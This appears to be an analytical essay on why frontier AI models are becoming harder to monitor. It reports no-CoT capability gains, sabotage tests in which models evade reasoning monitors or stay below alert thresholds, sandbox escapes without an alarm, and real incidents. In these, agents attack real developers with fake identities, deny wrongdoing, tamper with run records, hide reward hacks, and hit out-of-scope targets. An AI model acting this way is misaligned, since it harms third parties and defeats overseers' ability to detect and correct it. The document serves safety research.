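Other researchers have estimated models' time horizons without a chain of thought. A time horizon is how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5.5's at about three minutes, based on 43 benchmarks, and finds that the time horizon of frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives Astra a probable range of 15 to 40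 minutes, with outer limits of 8 minutes and an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to the maximum score on the test suite.

At one doubling a year, the rise from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 would have taken 2.3 to 3.7 years. Astra came out in September 2026. The researchers who estimated its horizon had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

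These minutes do not convert into steps of a plan, because a student may spend most of 40 minutes on false starts, while a model may recognise the type of problem at once. A developer therefore cannot use the figures to work out which cyberattacks a model could plan without writing anything down, though the figures suggest that the range of such tasks has grown.

Recurrent depth, in which a model runs the same layers several times before producing each token, may explain part of the increase. This architecture change, which Understanding AI reported at OpenAI, would let a model do steps internally that it once had to write out.

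Astra's gains fit this explanation. Its scores rose clearly on tasks that need several dependent steps, such as looking up one item to find the next, and extra passes through the layers should help with these. But a better base model could also raise the scores. Sheffield and colleagues thought Astra might be two or three times as deep as its predecessors, a much smaller increase than the rise in its time horizon. Unless extra depth has a disproportionate effect on time horizon, something else must have contributed too.

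### How training could raise controllability

OpenAI's November 2026 study of the model lifecycle found that model-generated training data and reinforcement learning can both raise controllability. Model-generated data could do this because a model that learns from another model's reasoning will also learn any habit of control in it. Nishimura-Gasparian's fine-tuning experiment showed that this can take only a few examples.

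Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI describes as a departure from previous models. In March, OpenAI had reported that OLMo-3-7B's controllability fell sharply during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

Differences in reasoning length and training could explain this. Part of OLMo's fall may have come from its reasoning getting longer, whereas Astra's reasoning is short. OLMo's training also rewarded only mathematics. Training for a general-purpose model normally rewards following instructions as well, and that habit could partly spread from the answer to the reasoning. Measuring both models at a fixed reasoning length throughout training would show how much of the difference remains, and repeating OLMo's training with instruction-following tasks would test whether the habit spreads.

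OpenAI is still investigating why Astra's controllability rose. It is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the reasoning took place. The accidental grading of GPT-5.4 Thinking and related models is not an obvious cause. OpenAI says this grading did not affect GPT-5.5, which has the lowest score in the series, so the rise came after the known cases of accidental grading. Models could still have passed on some effect through training data.

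OpenAI is also "quite confident" that architecture changes did not cause the difference in controllability, but it finds that controllability rose together with no-CoT capability. A plausible reason is that a model that can solve the problem internally does not need its reasoning as working memory, so it can choose words that satisfy the instruction rather than words that help with the problem. Astra's description of the sunlit desk is an extreme example of this.

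If that explanation is right, recurrent depth could raise controllability indirectly by raising no-CoT capability. To support its statement, OpenAI would then need evidence that this indirect effect is also small, and its system card provides none. Comparing two versions of Astra that differ in the number of passes through the layers but are otherwise trained identically would help settle the question.

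### Astra's fall in monitorability

The evidence that Astra can evade monitors on purpose comes largely from adversarial evaluations, in which OpenAI instructs the model to evade them. OpenAI describes its findings about Astra in general as based largely on these evaluations, but Astra was also harder to monitor on OpenAI's standard suite, where nobody had asked it to hide anything.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor in those standard tests. When it read only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol's own records at most lengths. It also did worse with the full context, but better with only the actions and answers.

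Most of the loss came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also left the channel empty, or nearly empty, more often than Sol. When the models' reasoning was compared at matched, longer lengths, the difference between them largely disappeared in several tests, including one about impossible coding tasks. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a monitor can use only the reasoning a model actually writes, and at medium effort Astra wrote much less than Sol.

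On the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a reward hack as ordinary code modularisation, while Sol more often described it openly as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI considers this consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, in which a model argues towards a conclusion it already favours, but not proof of deliberate concealment. The coding agent with the leap-year problem would be doing the same if it called its special case "a separate handler for known dates".

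Longer reasoning did not close the gap in two tests, one about destructive actions and the other a health test called Patient Opinion. In Patient Opinion, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the change. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the change more often than Sol's did, which made them easier to monitor.

This is the reverse of the pattern Young found in open-weight models, where the reasoning often admitted an influence that the answer left out. OpenAI does not report how often Astra's reasoning and answer diverged in the same response, so the frequency of the reversed pattern is unknown. A monitor that read only the reasoning channel would miss admissions that appear only in the answer.

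Other apparent gains in action-only monitoring did not reflect greater openness. In a test with a secret side task, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them more clumsily. OpenAI attributes the better detection to this clumsiness rather than to a weaker intention to conceal. OpenAI also reports results for some kinds of test with as few as three positive cases, so the scores for individual tests deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

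### Evasion on instruction

For the adversarial tests, OpenAI built isolated copies of parts of its internal systems. An agent received a real coding task and a secret order to sabotage those systems, such as by disabling monitoring or moving protected model weights. OpenAI removed the order from the record it gave the monitor.

Astra evaded monitors that read only the reasoning much more often than Sol did, especially when it had step-by-step instructions for the sabotage or was set to low effort. In both conditions, the model has less to work out in writing, so its reasoning contains less for a monitor to find, as the necessity argument predicts. In both versions of the test, Astra used fewer reasoning tokens than Sol at every matched effort level above zero.

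Monitors that could also see the actions did much better. A monitor designed for this test and tuned to miss as little as possible caught almost all the sabotage when it had the full record. In a rare exception, Astra presented the sabotage as a permitted test alongside genuine work, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

OpenAI's production monitoring system was less reliable when only its highest-priority alerts counted. The system gives each problem a priority and pages the security team only for the highest. Astra sometimes kept its sabotage below that level. A lower-priority flag is still recorded, but people may read it too late to stop the action.

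OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside ordinary, unrelated text. OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no chain of thought. This is reassuring about hidden codes, but the range of such misconduct grows as models become more capable without a chain of thought. A model that can solve math problems that take a student 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning has less need for a hidden code than a model limited to 6-minute problems.

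### Fewer flags from a less revealing model

OpenAI released Astra despite these results mainly because it judged Astra better aligned than Sol. To estimate how Astra would behave inside the company, OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past tasks from Codex, its coding tool, with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's.

Part of this difference could arise because OpenAI identified misconduct by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less than Sol's. If, hypothetically, the monitor had caught 80% of Sol's serious misconduct and only 40% of Astra's, the true numbers would have been about 91 and 85. The flags alone therefore cannot establish that misconduct halved.

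Tests that score actions provide better evidence. Without being told to attack the decoy service, Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, while Astra mounted none. In another test, where a second model had just refused permission for a command, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI built that test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra had not been trained on it.

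These results suggest a real improvement, at least in the situations tested. But in the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed every case in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. However, Astra writes down less than Sol, and this check cannot remove cases in which a model was aware of being tested but did not write it down.

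OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not stated the limit. Possible substitutes include reading a model's internal activations and training models to confess misconduct.

### AISI's tests of several developers' models

The loss extends beyond OpenAI. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (May 2026), drew on 25 interviews with experts and concluded that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. Taylor, writing about the work in a personal capacity, thought that people could still usually catch AI systems that misbehaved deliberately, for instance by monitoring their reasoning, but that this might be "easy-mode" compared with what was to come.

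AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) followed in December with results from the institute's pre-release tests. 凤凰网科技 reports the main figures.

| Property | Recent models | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of mathematics solved without written working | About 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra | At most about 6 minutes |
| Leaving specified content out of the reasoning on instruction | Better, but hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words | Worse |
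| Leaving a weakly protected sandbox without an alarm | 45% of attempts for Claude Mythos 5.2; 32% for a model code-named DERWENT | Under 15% of attempts |

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor in the sandbox test read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The figures come from simulations. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. AISI has not said who developed DERWENT.

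The 45% also excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. About 16% of all its runs therefore ended in an undetected escape (45% of the remaining 36%). The 45% is a better measure of how well the model evades the monitor once it tries, while the 16% is a better measure of how often an operator would face the problem in this test. Without earlier models' refusal rates, a reader cannot compare the models on this overall rate.

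The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex operations. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, particularly where misconduct is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

Google DeepMind also says that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its previous models, according to 凤凰网科技. In AISI's tests, Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, and Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test.

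Argon's remark clearly shows that models don't always treat the reasoning channel as private, but it does not show that Argon wrote differently because of what it had inferred. To find out, AISI would have to compare Argon's conduct and candour in runs with and without that inference, and even then the runs might differ in other ways.

Models mention that they might be under evaluation much less often in ordinary use than in tests. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models from November. In one test, the models wrote that they might be under evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model. In the real Codex sessions that OpenAI examined, the rates were 4.6% to 23.5%. A test that models can recognize can therefore give a poor estimate of how much their reasoning will disclose in real use, although real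 sessions also involve different tasks.

### Changes that the boundary could explain

GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra all have an analysis channel, and OpenAI's examples give them identical instructions about it. Because the boundary between channels did not change, it cannot by itself explain why controllability rose from 1.7% to 60.9%. It might still have contributed if stronger models are better at learning separate habits for the two channels.

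| Change | What the boundary could contribute | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Models solve harder problems without writing | Nothing, when a task demands an immediate number | Better base models, recurrent depth |
| Models control their reasoning text better | Separate habits for reasoning and answer | Reinforcement learning, model-generated data, less need for the text |
| Astra's reasoning is shorter or empty | A channel that the model can leave empty while it acts | Less need for written steps |
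| Astra discloses some influences in the answer but not in the reasoning | Separate habits for reasoning and answer | Training that makes answers more open |
| More agents leave a sandbox undetected by an action-only monitor | Nothing about what the monitor reads | Greater skill, weaknesses in the monitor |

The first and last rows are the most useful for ruling out the boundary as the main problem. Models also improved greatly where no reasoning was possible, and monitors that ignore the reasoning performed worse. We would not expect either change if formats were the main problem. Greater general capability is a simpler explanation for both, and architecture probably contributed to the first.

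Astra's missing reasoning in the middle rows is ambiguous. The model may have had nothing to work out, or it may have learned to keep its plans out of a channel where a monitor might find them. Its response to the honeypot notice supports the second explanation in one narrow setting. OpenAI has not tested a version of Astra without a separate channel, so the data cannot show whether an undivided format would have preserved more of the reasoning.

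The decline is unlikely to come from the details of one format, because Claude uses thinking blocks where OpenAI's models use an analysis channel. But comparing developers cannot show whether separating reasoning from answers caused the decline, because Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models all do this, which leaves no control. They also share many training methods, and a common method could have weakened monitoring in all of them.

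### What recorded reasoning revealed in real incidents

Real incidents test whether the reasoning helps when nobody has planted the misconduct. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI later used for the decoy test. To study how the agents came to cooperate, OpenAI looked at what its models write when given very similar problems.

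In 43% of a sample of Sol's records, the reasoning included speculation about whether other agents were present and whether they could be contacted. Such reasoning is evidence about motive that a list of network requests might not provide. For example, a request to an unfamiliar address could be a search for the assigned target or for a collaborator, and the reasoning can show which.

Astra speculated about other agents in under 4% of cases. A test of the models' actions suggests that this drop was not just a loss of evidence caused by Astra writing less in general. OpenAI placed a simulated message board containing instructions to misbehave where an agent would come across it during a browsing task. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and followed the instructions in none.

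Agents send each other messages through tool calls, outside the reasoning channel. A monitor that reads one agent's reasoning may find a plan to contact another agent, but it needs the tool calls to see what they told each other. It also needs both agents' records, because the receiving agent may act on a message whose purpose appears only in the sender's reasoning.

According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's agents have also tried to alter their own run records and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. Without that reasoning, investigators might have struggled to tell sabotage of the records from a clumsy repair.

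In late July, AISI was testing seven models on simulated company networks with internet access when some agents acted against real people and systems. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

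In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure a developer to accept it, but the developer refused. In its reasoning, the agent had considered whether this was a simulation and found it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real". It still concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

The record is unusually informative about the agent's state of mind, but it does not establish its motive. The agent might have made an honest mistake about its surroundings, or it might have adopted whatever belief let it continue. To investigate, AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of the events so far, then either let it carry on or asked whether the attack would cause harm.

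The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but Mythos 5 attacked just as often. It also attacked after agreeing that the attack would be harmful. It wrongly argued that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real.

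AISI describes the pattern as motivated reasoning because a model that was merely confused should sometimes err in the other direction. It found the pattern more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Claude models. Such reasoning is harder for a monitor to use than an open statement of intent. The text is legible and the model may need it to reach its decision, but it presents the attack as harmless, so a monitor has to check the claim that the target is simulated against the rest of the record.

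Much of the conduct also took place outside the reasoning channel. The agent publicly denied wrongdoing when another user identified its code as malicious, and claimed to have corrected an accident while it substituted a new version. In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent left its account details where other agents could find them, and later added instructions for coordination. These messages were actions, so a monitor that read only the reasoning channel would have had to infer them from any plans the agents wrote there.

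AISI discovered the activity through its security monitoring rather than the reasoning, when the monitoring flagged a connection to Tor, an anonymising network. It stopped the runs within about an hour and has since begun to build real-time monitoring into its evaluations. Anthropic says its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

A later simulation with Astra shows that a model can also reason about a rule and then break it. According to OpenAI, AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, Astra considered the permitted scope in all of its reasoning but still often attacked targets outside it. Sometimes it asked for permission, recognised in its reasoning that the only reply was an automated message, and proceeded anyway.

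Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the task did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when the task more explicitly ruled it out. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. AISI is still investigating whether Astra would attack only when it correctly believes that the environment is simulated. Mythos 5 had also reasoned that its targets were simulated, although they were real people.
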